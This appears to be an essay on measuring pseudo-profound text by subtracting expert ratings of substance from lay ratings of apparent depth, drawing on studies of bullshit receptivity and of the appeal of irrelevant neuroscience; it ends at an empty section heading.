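# The gap between expert and lay ratings as a measure of pseudo-profundity

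## What pseudo-profundity is and why it is hard to measure

A text is pseudo-profound when it seems deep but has little or no substance. A common example is "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", which a website assembled at random from a list of impressive words. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) asked people to rate such sentences, and on average participants found them at least somewhat profound. The paper brought the subject into experimental psychology. Philosophers had already been writing about bullshit for decades, and the word is a technical term in this literature.

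Pseudo-profound text seems deep but lacks substance, and these two properties need different evidence. Researchers can find out whether a text seems deep by asking its readers. Most of the difficulty in measurement comes from judging substance, because it depends on the text and its subject, and readers who have just been impressed by the text are poor judges of it.

### Two accounts of bullshit

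Frankfurt (1988), in *On bullshit*, started the philosophical discussion by distinguishing the bullshitter from the liar. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead his audience away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Frankfurt develops this idea from an anecdote about Wittgenstein, who visited a friend, Fania Pascal, after her tonsil operation. When she said she felt like a dog that had been run over, he answered in disgust that she had no idea what such a dog feels. As Frankfurt reads the story, her fault, if it was one, was that she wasn't trying to get things right. He calls this "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit. Bullshit can therefore happen to be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing but is still fake because of how it was made.

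Scoring texts for bullshit is difficult because whether a text is bullshit depends on whether its author was indifferent to the truth. Two paragraphs could match word for word and only one of them be bullshit, and a reader could not tell which from the text alone.

In *Deeper into Bullshit*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen examines a different kind of bullshit, found in academic writing, and defines it by the text rather than the author's state of mind. A text is bullshit in his sense when it is unclarifiable, meaning that it is obscure and any clear statement offered in its place is no longer recognisable as a version of the original. His example is a sentence by the French philosopher Étienne Balibar, who describes dialectic as a form of explanation "specifically adapted to the determinant intervention of class struggle" in history. Cohen thinks the sentence sounds good when read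 quickly but proves to be a paradigm of bullshit when read slowly. He also knows Balibar to be an honest thinker, which would clear Balibar of bullshit on Frankfurt's account but makes no difference on Cohen's. A bluffer can also try to produce bullshit and write good sense by accident.

Cohen prints a suggestion from his colleague Michael Otsuka about how honest people end up writing unclarifiable sentences. Many academics aim at profundity, and when they write a clear sentence, they can see that it isn't profound. They can't see this when the sentence is unclarifiable, so they can go on thinking it is deep.

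Cohen declines to define clarity, but he offers a partial test, which he credits to Arthur J. Brown: a text is unclear if adding or removing a "not" leaves it equally plausible. If "Hidden meaning does not transform unparalleled abstract beauty" seems as plausible as the original, the reader has not grasped a claim in either. A text that passes this test can still be unclear in other ways, for instance because nobody can see why one statement should support the next.

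According to Prospect magazine, Frankfurt replied by asking what counts as "clear", since Cohen would not say. A text may look obscure because it is original or complex. Cohen had already granted that people with different background beliefs apply different standards of clarity, and he answered that some of them might be wrong. No doubt some are, but his answer doesn't identify which ones, so a measure built on his idea has to specify whose judgement of clarity it relies on.

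A measure of pseudo-profundity still has to start from Cohen's definition, which covers text that cannot be made clear, or from one like it, because raters see only the text. Cohen recommends that critics go after "the product, which is visible, and not the process, which is not". For text from a language model, it is unclear whether there is even a state of mind to ask about. Cohen's definition does need to be widened to include obscure passages that can be made clear but turn out to be commonplaces, since these also seem deep and have almost no substance.

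### Falsehood, nonsense, banality and difficulty

Pseudo-profound text seldom makes a claim definite enough to refute. A false statement, by contrast, can be clear. Pennycook and colleagues mention an example from earlier research on belief, "The heart produces all mental activity", which anyone who knows a little physiology can say is wrong.

Open nonsense has no meaning either, but nobody mistakes it for profundity. The stock example no longer seems deep when its words are scrambled into "Unparalleled transforms meaning beauty hidden abstract". Pennycook and colleagues attribute this to syntax, because a grammatical sentence implies that somebody was trying to communicate something. A banality such as "Newborn babies require constant attention" is meaningful and true, but it does not seem deep. When Pennycook and colleagues asked people to rate the profundity of ten such statements, about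 80% of the ratings were the lowest available.

Difficult but sound technical prose is a hard case for measuring pseudo-profundity because most people may find it as opaque as a random sentence. *It's still bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2016), part of a later exchange with a critic, includes the sentence "The correlations were significantly different from one another according to a William's test". To most people this is at least as opaque as "Perceptual reality transcends subtle truth", one of the random sentences, but a statistician can explain what it means. People who did well on a set of reasoning problems tended to give random sentences lower ratings. The correlation was −0.36 for the five sentences that readers had found most profound and −0.23 for the five they had found least profound. The test checks whether a difference of that size, between two correlations from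 the same people, could easily have come about by chance, and here it probably could not (p = 0.038).

The plain version is recognisably what the original meant, so the original passes Cohen's criterion. But only someone who knows some statistics could have written the plain version. A lay reader shown both opaque sentences cannot tell which one can be restated plainly without losing its meaning, so a lay rating of depth cannot identify pseudo-profundity by itself.

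### The Bullshit Receptivity scale

The best-known instrument in the area is the Bullshit Receptivity scale. Pennycook and colleagues took its first ten sentences from two websites. One shuffles words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a popular author on alternative medicine, into grammatical sentences such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". The other, the New Age Bullshit Generator, does the same with a list of profound-sounding words compiled by its creator, Seb Pearce. The instructions described the sentences only as "statements taken from relevant websites" and defined profound as "of deep meaning; of great and broadly inclusive significance". Participants were asked to think for a moment about what each sentence might mean, then rate it as 1 (not at all profound), 2 (somewhat), 3 (fairly), 4 (definitely) or 5 (very profound). A person's receptivity is the mean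 of their ratings.

For comparison, later studies added Chopra's own vague tweets, motivational quotations in plain language ("A wet person does not fear the rain"), and the mundane statements about topics such as babies. The mean ratings were as follows.

| Study | Participants analysed | Random sentences | Chopra's tweets | Motivational quotations | Mundane statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
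| 1 | 279 | 2.6 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 187 | 2.46 | 2.77 | – | – |
| 3 | 114 | 2.72 (with tweets) | included at left | 3.05 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 232 | 2.29 | – | 3.13 | – |

So random sentences got far higher ratings than plain truths, and in the third study they came fairly close to the quotations. People differed a good deal. In the first study, 27% of the students gave the random sentences a mean rating above 3, and 18% gave them a mean below 2. Those who gave high ratings tended to have lower verbal intelligence (r = −0.37), did worse on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer (r = −0.33), and were more religious (r = 0.27). Much of the research since has also looked for traits that go with high ratings. In *Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems*, Sepúlveda-Páez, Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues pooled this research in twelve meta-analyses to find which variables go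 with receptivity.

Pennycook and colleagues also tested whether receptive people specifically failed to spot empty sentences or just rated everything highly. They measured each person's "bullshit sensitivity" by subtracting their mean rating of the random sentences from their mean rating of the quotations. Sensitivity correlated with better reasoning in the third study (r = 0.23) but not reliably in the fourth (r = 0.10). In *Openness/Intellect and Susceptibility to Pseudo-Profound Bullshit*, Bainbridge, Quinlan and colleagues (2018) suspect that the response scale was the problem, because four of its five options attribute some profundity to the sentence. Someone who rates the random sentences 2 and the quotations 5 gets a sensitivity of 3 despite having been taken in, while someone who sees through every random sentence, rating them all 1, and rates the quotations 2 gets a sensitivity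 of only 1. Bainbridge and colleagues switched to a balanced four-point scale and statistically separated people's tendency to give high ratings from their ability to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. With these changes, more intelligent participants were generally better at telling them apart.

Sensitivity is the difference between one person's ratings of two sets of texts. Like receptivity, it describes the person. Both scores make sense only because the researchers know beforehand that the random sentences are meaningless.

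Dalton (2016), in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, objects that researchers don't know that the test sentences are meaningless. He read "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than a decade, and she found it interesting, even after he told her that a computer had written it. Dalton explains that in Buddhism "phenomena" are the passing thoughts and emotions that distract the mind, and contemplating wholeness can quiet them. Pennycook and colleagues replied that a sentence is bullshit because of how it was produced, whatever a reader later makes of it. This is Frankfurt's definition, and it works for random sentences. Bainbridge and colleagues add that a single item might be meaningful by luck but that the whole set very probably isn't. Dalton also weakens his own case by admitting that he cannot give a literal interpretation of the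 sentence about hidden meaning and that another item did not appeal to him.

Wilson (2025) points out in *Rethinking Bullshit Receptivity* that readers can't be responding to the fact that the statements were randomly generated, because they don't know it. He prefers to say that the scale tests whether people find statements that are unclarifiable, in Cohen's sense, profound. This seems right, but it means somebody has to judge whether the statements can be clarified, since random generation guarantees only that nobody cared whether they were true.

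Chopra's own tweets had no guarantee of either kind. A person wrote them, presumably meaning something. Pennycook and colleagues picked tweets that seemed vague to them, so in effect they acted as their own panel of judges. People's ratings of the tweets correlated very strongly with their ratings of the random sentences (r = 0.88), which shows that the same people admire both, but not that the tweets are empty. Ratings of the motivational quotations also correlated with ratings of the random sentences, though less strongly (r = 0.43 in the fourth study), and nobody infers from this that the quotations are empty.

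Like the tweets, a real essay was written by someone with some purpose, so we have to test whether it is empty rather than assume it, as we can with randomly generated text. Nobody appears to have published a validated instrument that scores texts in this way, so evidence on how one would perform has to come from experiments run for other purposes.

Making lay readers think harder is not enough, because failing to explain a text is good evidence against it only when the reader knows the subject. PsyPost's *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds* describes an experiment in which 136 people rated pseudo-profound statements and motivational quotations, wrote down why they found each one profound or not, and then rated them again. Their ratings of the pseudo-profound statements fell. But a lay reader who tried to explain the sentence about William's test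 would also get stuck.

### Subjects with and without an answer key

How much this matters depends on whether the subject has answers that can be checked. *Bullshit Makes the Art Grow Profounder*, by Turpin, Walker and colleagues, covers both extremes. Participants had to work out the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer is five cents, so a participant who wrote ten cents was wrong, however well he might have defended it. The same participants rated the profundity of sentences in the style of gallery texts, such as "There is no absence in not-making", on a five-point scale, and there was no correct answer to check their ratings against.

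Arithmetic and computer code are nearer to the first extreme. A reader can redo a sum, or run a program to see whether it does what its author promised, however impressive the description sounds. This helps only with the parts that someone can check. An essay on why a theorem matters, or a memo on why a company should rewrite its software, can be as hollow as writing on any other subject.

Criticism, philosophy and strategy have much less of this protection. A strategy eventually succeeds or fails, but often years later, when luck and other people's decisions have also affected the outcome. Clear writing doesn't always make a claim checkable either. Cohen borrows an example from David Miller, the assertion that people now spend much more time thinking about sex than people did a century ago, which everyone understands but nobody can check.

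Experts in philosophy may not even agree about which texts are hollow. Cohen sorted Marxist thought into analytic, pre-analytic and bullshit, and put the French philosopher Louis Althusser in the last group. Lewis devotes an article, *Is There Less Bullshit in For Marx than in Reading Capital?*, to whether that charge is fair. No experiment or calculation would settle the question, and the only evidence on the substance of such a text is the judgement of people who know the field.

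Under the proposed measure, two panels rate the same text. Lay readers rate how deep it seems, and experts in its subject rate how much it says that is clear, defensible and not trivial. The text's score is the mean lay rating (impressiveness) minus the mean expert rating (substance).

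## The gap defined, and the argument for it

With L for impressiveness and E for substance, the score, or gap, G, is

G = L − E

A positive gap means that the text impresses lay readers more than experts think it deserves. Lay panelists have no training in the text's subject, whatever their general education, so a chemistry professor can sit on the lay panel for an essay about Hegel. Expert panelists have demonstrated competence in the subject.

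No standard wording exists for the questions, but these two follow directly from the definitions:

- Lay panel: "How deep does this text seem to you?" Answers run from −3 (very shallow) to +3 (very deep).
- Expert panel: "How much does this text say that is clear, defensible and not trivial?" Answers run from −3 (almost nothing) to +3 (a great deal).

Both scales have as many options below the midpoint as above it, which avoids the fault that Bainbridge and colleagues found in the Bullshit Receptivity scale. The gap can range from −6 to +6. Suppose four lay readers give a company's strategy memo 2, 1, 3 and 0 for depth, and four experienced strategists give it −3, −2, −3 and −2 for substance. Then L is 1.5, E is −2.5 and the gap is 4.

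The experts' question has three conditions (clear, defensible and nontrivial) because a text can lack substance in different ways. It may be impossible to clarify, plainly wrong, or clear and true but trivial. The question uses "defensible" rather than the stronger "true" because experts in a field like philosophy often reject a thesis while granting that someone could reasonably hold it. Difficult but sound prose should still get high ratings from experts, since they can work out what it means.

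### One question or two

A simpler design would ask both panels the same question, such as "How good is this text?" Subtracting one rating from the other is then easy to justify, because both measure the same quality and the gap is the amount by which the two groups disagree about it. But people may call a text good or bad for reasons that have little to do with depth, and those reasons also affect the gap. For example, a lay reader may call an essay good because it is entertaining, and an expert may call it bad because it ignores the recent literature.

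Separate questions let the lay panel rate depth and the experts rate substance, but these are different properties, so subtracting one rating from the other needs a defence. The best defence is probably that a reader who calls a text deep is guessing about its content. Pennycook and colleagues told their participants that "profound" meant having deep meaning and great significance, and a text can't have either without saying something. On this view, L is the lay panel's estimate of something experts are better placed to judge, and G is the error in that estimate.

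The estimate is rough, because plenty of writing has substance without depth. Lay readers might give a competent guide to filing a tax return −2 for depth, while tax accountants give it +2 for substance, so its gap is −4. If both panels were asked instead how good the guide is, they might both answer +2, for a gap of 0. So a large negative gap under the two-question design may only mean that the text is useful and plain, and doesn't show that lay readers undervalue it.

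The question experts are asked also affects how they treat ornament, which is material that makes a text look deeper without adding to its content. If someone inserts an irrelevant equation into a sound argument, an expert asked how good the text is will probably rate it lower, but one asked how much content it has should leave the rating unchanged, because the argument is still there.

### The argument and its weak points

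The case for the gap as a measure of pseudo-profundity is short:

1. Lay ratings respond to how deep a text looks.
2. Expert ratings respond to how much substance it has.
3. So the difference between them isolates depth that is only apparent.

There is decent evidence that an explanation's appearance affects lay ratings. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* collects research finding that people tend to prefer explanations that are longer, include more causal factors, or add an empty label for the thing being explained. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) asked undergraduates and online workers to rate explanations of psychological findings from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying). Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12, although the extra words contributed nothing. Explanations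 that mentioned the brain averaged 0.34 and those that didn't averaged 0.11, although mentioning the brain also contributed nothing.

But lay ratings also respond to substance. In the same experiment, good explanations averaged 0.58, while circular ones, which only restated the finding, averaged −0.13. The 0.71 difference is about three times the effect of either length or brain talk. A high lay rating may therefore mean that the text looks deep, or that it is good and readers noticed.

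Even the response to irrelevant material may be more sensible than it looks. Leong and McKenzie (2020), in *Intentional Use of Logically Irrelevant Neuroscience Information*, propose that readers assume a detail is informative because the writer would otherwise have no reason to include it. If they are right, readers are misled more by trust in the writer than by the appeal of neuroscience. This also fits the idea that L is an estimate of substance, though the estimate would probably change if the panel had reason to suspect padding.

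Expert ratings have a similar problem, since experts respond to more than substance and don't always notice when it is missing. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019), in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences and in philosophy to judge explanations. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, report that the experts in that study rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, so they could generally tell them apart. But the standard deviation for the bad explanations was 1.97, so a fair number of individual ratings must have been positive. A small expert panel could easily include several people who are satisfied with an empty explanation.

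Even if both premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the panels differ in nothing else that affects their ratings. If experts are harsher about every text, every gap grows, and the score needs a correction for severity. Experts may also mark an impressive text low because its claim is clear and wrong. Such a text misleads its readers, but it isn't hollow the way a random sentence is. Asking the experts which of the three conditions a text fails would distinguish misleading texts from hollow ones.

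### A test on explanations with irrelevant neuroscience

*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) reports a well-known experiment that collected ratings from both experts and lay readers. It tested whether irrelevant neuroscience stops people from seeing that an explanation is bad. The researchers wrote four explanations for each of 18 psychological findings. One of the findings is the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it.

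The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less and project their own knowledge onto others. The circular explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Each explanation also had a version with an added remark that brain scans show the curse of knowledge arises from frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. The remark does not help explain the finding in either case.

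The raters were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. They rated only how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to +3. Each novice and each expert read both good and circular explanations, but either all with added neuroscience or all without it, so measuring its effect in these groups means comparing different people. The students read all four kinds. The added neuroscience raised their ratings of circular explanations, as it did the novices', so taking a course in the subject apparently did not prevent this effect.

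The last column of the table below shows the gaps, with the novices as the lay panel and the experts as the expert panel. Weisberg and colleagues did not calculate these gaps, which come from simple arithmetic on the means.

| Explanation | Novices (L) | Experts (E) | Gap (L − E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, plain | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Good, ornamented | 0.90 | −0.22 | 1.12 |
| Circular, plain | −0.73 | −1.07 | 0.34 |
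| Circular, ornamented | 0.16 | −0.87 | 1.03 |

Adding brain talk raises the gap by 0.67 for a good explanation and by 0.69 for a circular one. Replacing a good explanation with a circular one hardly changes the gap, and if anything lowers it by about 0.1. So in this experiment the gap is a measure of brain talk rather than circularity. The circular explanation with brain talk comes closest to being pseudo-profound, since it is empty and looks better than its plain version, but the good explanation with brain talk has the largest gap of the four.

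The two increases of about 0.7 in the gap also have different causes. With the good explanation, the ornament raised the novices' rating by only 0.04 and lowered the experts' by 0.63, so nearly all of the change came from the experts. With the circular explanation, it raised the novices' rating by 0.89 and the experts' by 0.20. Only the novices' reaction to the circular text looks like people being taken in. Someone who saw only the gaps could not tell whether novices had been taken in or experts had been annoyed by padding.

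#### Why circularity cancels out

Circularity has little effect on the gap because both panels noticed it. Among the plain explanations, the novices rated the circular one 1.59 lower than the good one, and the experts rated it 1.48 lower, so subtracting one panel's ratings from the other's removes almost all of the effect. For plain text that is arguably the right result, because an empty explanation that everyone recognizes as empty isn't pseudo-profound. But the novices also partly noticed the circularity in the ornamented explanations, where they rated the circular version 0.74 lower and the experts rated it 0.65 lower. Subtraction removes most of the effect there too, although the gap should register it.

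A small model helps to show when this will happen. Let S be the real substance of a text and A its look of depth. Suppose that experts respond only to substance, and that lay readers respond to both:

E = S

L = aS + bA

Here a is how strongly lay ratings follow substance, compared with expert ratings, and b is how strongly they follow the look of depth. Then

G = L − E = bA − (1 − a)S

If lay readers recognise substance as well as experts do, a is 1, the last term vanishes, and the gap depends only on how the text looks. If they can't recognise substance at all, a is 0 and the gap becomes bA − S, which is large when a text looks deep but has little substance, as a measure of pseudo-profundity should be. In the 2008 data, a was about 1.1, judging by how far each panel marked down the circular explanations.

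The argument for the gap is strongest when lay readers are bad judges of substance. The explanations in this experiment were a poor case for it, because anyone can notice that an explanation repeats the finding by comparing two sentences, without knowing any psychology. Lay readers would find it much harder to judge an essay in philosophy or a paragraph of statistics, so a should be lower there. Asking about depth should also lower a. Pennycook and colleagues' participants rated plain truths about babies very low for profundity, which would be unlikely if their ratings had followed substance.

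#### What the single question did to the result

The model also assumes that experts ignore ornament, but the experts in the 2008 study did not, perhaps because they rated how satisfying the explanations were rather than their substance. An irrelevant sentence about the frontal lobe makes an explanation less satisfying, at least to someone who knows the sentence is irrelevant, but it doesn't reduce the explanation's substance. If the experts had answered the substance question, they might have rated each ornamented text the same as its plain version. With the novices' ratings unchanged, the gap would then be 0.45 for the good plain explanation, 0.49 for the good ornamented one, 0.34 for the circular plain one and 1.23 for the circular ornamented one, which is the text the gap should identify.

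This is a guess about how experts would behave, and nobody seems to have tested it. The novices' ratings would presumably change too if the question were about depth. But the guess suggests that the failure in the 2008 data comes at least partly from using one question, and that the study is worth repeating with two.

Lay readers' satisfaction is an imprecise measure. *The Message or the Messenger*, a series of studies with mock jurors, found that people who heard a more satisfying explanation from a witness also rated that witness as more expert. Jurors' satisfaction ratings accounted for half of the variance in their expertise ratings. A satisfaction rating may therefore partly reflect the reader's opinion of the author.

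#### Problems with the texts and the groups

The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Critiquing a Classic*, points out that the ornamented explanations in the 2008 experiment were also longer and more complex, and that either the length or the complexity could have impressed the novices. This matters less for the gap than for the original question, because useless length is also ornament, and a measure of pseudo-profundity should respond to it. A more serious objection is that the groups may have differed in more than expertise. The novices averaged 20 years old and the experts 27, and Neuroskeptic could not find out the novices' level of education or how the researchers had recruited them. Part of every gap in the table may come from such differences.

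Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, found a problem in the wording. In the plain circular version, the restatement came directly after "This curse happens because", so its circularity was easy to see. In the ornamented version, a mention of the frontal lobe followed those words instead, and the restatement moved to its own sentence. The novices may have raised their ratings partly because the circularity was harder to spot, regardless of any appeal the neuroscience had.

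They rewrote each explanation to put the neuroscience in a separate sentence at the end, and asked 91 undergraduates to rate its quality. The neuroscience now raised ratings by 0.88 on average, with no sign of a difference between good and circular explanations. So lay readers may also rate good texts higher for ornament, and the wording used in 2008 may explain why neuroscience raised novices' ratings of good explanations by only 0.04. This experiment had no expert panel, so we can't calculate gaps from it. But if lay readers raise their ratings of both kinds of text equally, ornament will again add about the same to the gap whether or not the text explains anything.

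Hiding a fault and making an explanation more appealing can both raise L, and both probably occur. In another of their 2015 experiments, Weisberg and colleagues asked people to choose between a good and a circular explanation of the same finding, or to call them equal. People picked the good one in 63.5% of trials when neither explanation mentioned the brain and in 72.0% when both did. When only the circular one did, this fell to 51.7%, mainly because of the undergraduates.

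In the conditions with brain talk, participants referred to the brain in 58% of the reasons they gave for their choices, and in 84% of those references they counted it in the explanation's favour. Some people weren't impressed, including an online worker who called the frontal lobe material "mumbo jumbo".

### The replication by Väth and colleagues

Väth and colleagues repeated the experiment online with the same 18 findings and registered their predictions beforehand. They had planned for 1,000 participants but ran out of time, and analyzed 1,624 ratings from 430 people. Most participants rated four explanations, one of each kind, from −3 to +3. Again, participants rated only the quality of each explanation. The researchers asked people to place themselves at one of six levels of expertise, instead of recruiting separate groups of novices and experts.

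| Level | Expertise | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | High school not completed | 37 |
| 1 | Finished high school | 124 |
| 2 | University degree, general | 112 |
| 3 | Science degree | 73 |
| 4 | Doctorate in neuroscience or a related field | 33 |
| 5 | Academic post in such a field, from postdoc to professor | 51 |

Adding neuroscience did raise the ratings of less expert participants, and its effect shrank as expertise rose (p < 0.001), which is the result that matters most for the gap. Calculated from the published estimates, the effect reaches zero somewhere between a science degree and a PhD in neuroscience, and is negative above that. Ornament would therefore widen the gap between less and more expert readers' ratings, as it did in 2008.

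Good explanations also got higher ratings than circular ones, 0.89 against 0.20 on average. Väth and colleagues had expected this difference to increase with expertise, but they found no significant increase. Some people with years of academic experience gave 2 or 3 points to explanations that only repeated the finding. The researchers also found no significant evidence that neuroscience helps circular explanations more than good ones, a main result in 2008. They didn't find the three-way interaction they had predicted either, in which the effect of neuroscience would depend on both the explanation's quality and the reader's expertise.

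Of these results, the missing increase with expertise is the biggest problem for the gap. If experts are no better than lay readers at telling an explanation from a restatement, then a is close to 1 in the model above and substance has almost no effect on the score. The evidence for this is not strong, though, because only 84 participants were at the top two levels of expertise and the researchers had not calculated in advance how many they would need to detect such an interaction.

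The experts studied by Hopkins and colleagues rated good explanations 2.19 points higher than bad ones, while the students in three experiments by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues rated them only 0.70 to 0.80 points higher. The studies used different texts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that experts have a real advantage on at least some material.

Ratings also depended heavily on the topic. In the replication, average ratings differed among the 18 findings by about as much as they differed between good and circular explanations. This would be a serious problem for a score based on lay ratings alone, since a text could do well just because its topic is appealing. Subtracting one panel's ratings from the other's cancels the topic's effect only if the topic appeals equally to both panels.

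Väth and colleagues also report a classroom version of the experiment, run with biology and biochemistry students from 2008 to 2022. The students rated explanations of only one phenomenon, the curse of knowledge, on a scale from −2 to +2. On average, the 887 students gave the good explanation 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, and the circular one −0.04 without and 0.07 with it. They responded rather like the experts of 2008, in that adding neuroscience lowered their ratings of the good explanation and barely raised those of the circular one. University students are the usual lay readers in this research, but these results suggest that science students may not be suitable for that role. The averages also varied between years and settled into a stable pattern only after about 400 ratings, or roughly 100 for each version of the text.

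### How much ornament raises lay ratings in general

*Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) pooled 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 participants, that compared material with and without neuroscience. On average, the neuroscience raised ratings by 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31). That is a little under half a point on a seven-point scale, based on the standard deviation of about 1.8 points in the 2015 experiments by Weisberg and colleagues. In the 2008 study, neuroscience raised novices' ratings of circular explanations by about twice as much.

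The effect varied a lot between experiments. The prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new experiment of this kind would probably fall, runs from −0.22 to 0.72. So ornament of this sort might do nothing for a particular set of texts, or even put lay readers off. There were also signs of publication bias, so experiments with weak results may have gone unpublished and the true average may be lower. In their poster *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*, Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023) describe three preregistered studies of how credible people find scientific explanations. They found no general advantage for explanations with reductive jargon, which is jargon from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological.

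Some of the variation comes from how researchers collect the ratings. Bennett and McLaughlin found larger effects when the same people saw material both with and without neuroscience. So a lay panel's rating of a text depends partly on what else the panel reads, and two gaps are comparable only if the panels read similar sets of texts.

The question raters are asked also matters. Neuroscience had a stronger effect on people's satisfaction and sense of understanding than on how convincing they found the material or their verdicts as mock jurors. *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) notes, in a short summary of the work, that the effects don't lead to objective changes in understanding. A lay panel that rates how convincing a text is would therefore probably produce a smaller gap than one that rates how satisfying it is, even with the same text and experts.

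## What impresses lay readers

The gap can measure pseudo-profundity only if lay ratings reflect how deep a text looks. But lay readers may rate a text highly either because they can't follow it and think it deep, or because they can follow it easily and like it. Only obscurity makes a text pseudo-profound, so the question put to the lay panel has to distinguish the effect of obscurity from that of ease.

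### Depth from obscurity

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber uses the term "guru effect" for readers' tendency to take obscurity for depth. People usually trust a respected author to have something worth saying. If they can't understand a passage by such an author, they are more likely to conclude that its meaning is beyond them than that it has none. This is often reasonable. A student who can't follow a physics textbook shouldn't assume it is wrong, though the student also couldn't tell it from a good imitation.

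Turpin and colleagues tested whether nonsense can make something else seem more profound. They showed students abstract images, some with titles that a program had randomly assembled from words common in the art world, such as "The Deaf Echo", and asked them to rate how profound each image was from 1 to 5. Two of the experiments also included plain titles such as "Objects in Tint", because any title might raise the ratings by suggesting that someone had taken trouble over the image. A research assistant made most of the images with drawing tools that left much of the result to chance, and the rest came from the website of the Museum of Modern Art in New York.

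| Images | Students | Nonsense title | Plain title | No title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated, experiment 1 | 200 | 2.60 | – | 2.31 |
| Computer-generated, experiment 2 | 218 | 2.68 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| Computer-generated, experiment 3 | 200 | 2.34 | 2.06 | 2.05 |
| Museum works, experiment 3 | 200 | 2.99 | 2.70 | 2.76 |

Nonsense titles raised the students' ratings by between 0.23 and 0.38 points compared with no title, while plain titles added almost nothing. But the students weren't responding only to titles, since they rated untitled museum works higher than computer-generated images with nonsense titles.

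Obscurity may not have been what impressed the students. "The Deaf Echo" is harder to understand than "Objects in Tint", but also more evocative. Turpin and colleagues mention earlier research in which titles helped people make sense of abstract art, so some students may have felt that the title explained the image. To test the effect of obscurity alone, an experiment would need equally evocative titles, only some of which have a meaning that someone could explain.

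In a fourth experiment, 200 people rated sentences instead of images. Thirty of the sentences came from real writing about art, such as exhibition descriptions and essays by art historians. These averaged 2.81 for profundity, slightly below the 3.07 for the random sentences of the Bullshit Receptivity scale. People who rated the art sentences highly tended to rate the random ones highly too (r = 0.69), but their ratings of motivational quotations were unrelated (r = 0.03). So a tendency to rate everything highly doesn't fully explain the link between art writing and random sentences. This link still doesn't show that the art sentences are empty, for the same reason as with Chopra's tweets.

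#### Nonsense physics

Obscure text doesn't always seem deep. Psychologists made nonsense physics statements by taking real physical laws and replacing the main words with random ones from a physics glossary. One statement mentions "the total magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon". When 200 people rated how profound such statements sounded, from 1 to 5, the average was 1.93, compared with 3.68 for random sentences from the Bullshit Receptivity scale. The researchers had defined "profound-sounding" as seeming to be about the meaning or nature of existence, which explains part of the difference. But it seems that a text has to be hard to follow and also sound as if it is about something important before people call it deep. A lay panel might therefore give a nonsense physics paper a low rating, and the gap between expert and lay ratings would be too small to detect it.

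About 900 other people rated how true the statements were. They gave the nonsense 2.75 on average and real physical laws 3.01, so they could barely tell them apart. In the model above, *a* is how strongly lay ratings follow substance, compared with expert ratings. If physicists gave the real laws 5 and the nonsense 1, *a* would be 0.26 ÷ 4, or about 0.07. It was about 1.1 for the explanations in the 2008 neuroscience experiment. These people rated truth rather than depth, and the physicists' ratings are hypothetical, but the contrast supports the expectation that lay readers judge substance much less well in a technical subject than when they only have to notice a repetition.

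### Approval from ease

Poetry shows how obscurity can count against a text. In one experiment, 696 Americans rated ten poems on seven-point scales. Well-known poets wrote five of the poems, and ChatGPT 3.5, an early chatbot model, wrote the other five in the style of other well-known poets. On average, participants rated the overall quality of the ChatGPT poems 1.05 points higher, and every ChatGPT poem scored higher than every human poem.

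The researchers think the ChatGPT poems did well because they were easier to understand. Each had an obvious subject, such as sadness or the beauty of nature, whereas one of the human poems was T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", which compares a newspaper's readers to a field of corn. In a companion experiment, 1,634 people guessed whether poems were by a human or a machine, and had the option to explain their guesses. About 90% of these participants read poetry a few times a year at most. They wrote some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about ChatGPT's.

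This looks like the reverse of the guru effect, possibly because that effect depends on readers seeing the author as an authority. Participants who suspected that a machine had written a poem had no reason to assume that a confusing line meant something, and could take it for a malfunction.

Readers have shown a similar preference for machine writing in fiction. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) covers a study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. Weisberg also led the experiments on irrelevant neuroscience. According to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, more than 1,600 people each rated one of six short stories, three by humans and three by ChatGPT, for quality and engagement. The ChatGPT stories scored higher on both. This doesn't establish a general preference for ChatGPT's fiction, because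 with only three stories of each kind, the result could depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

### Why the question has to ask about depth

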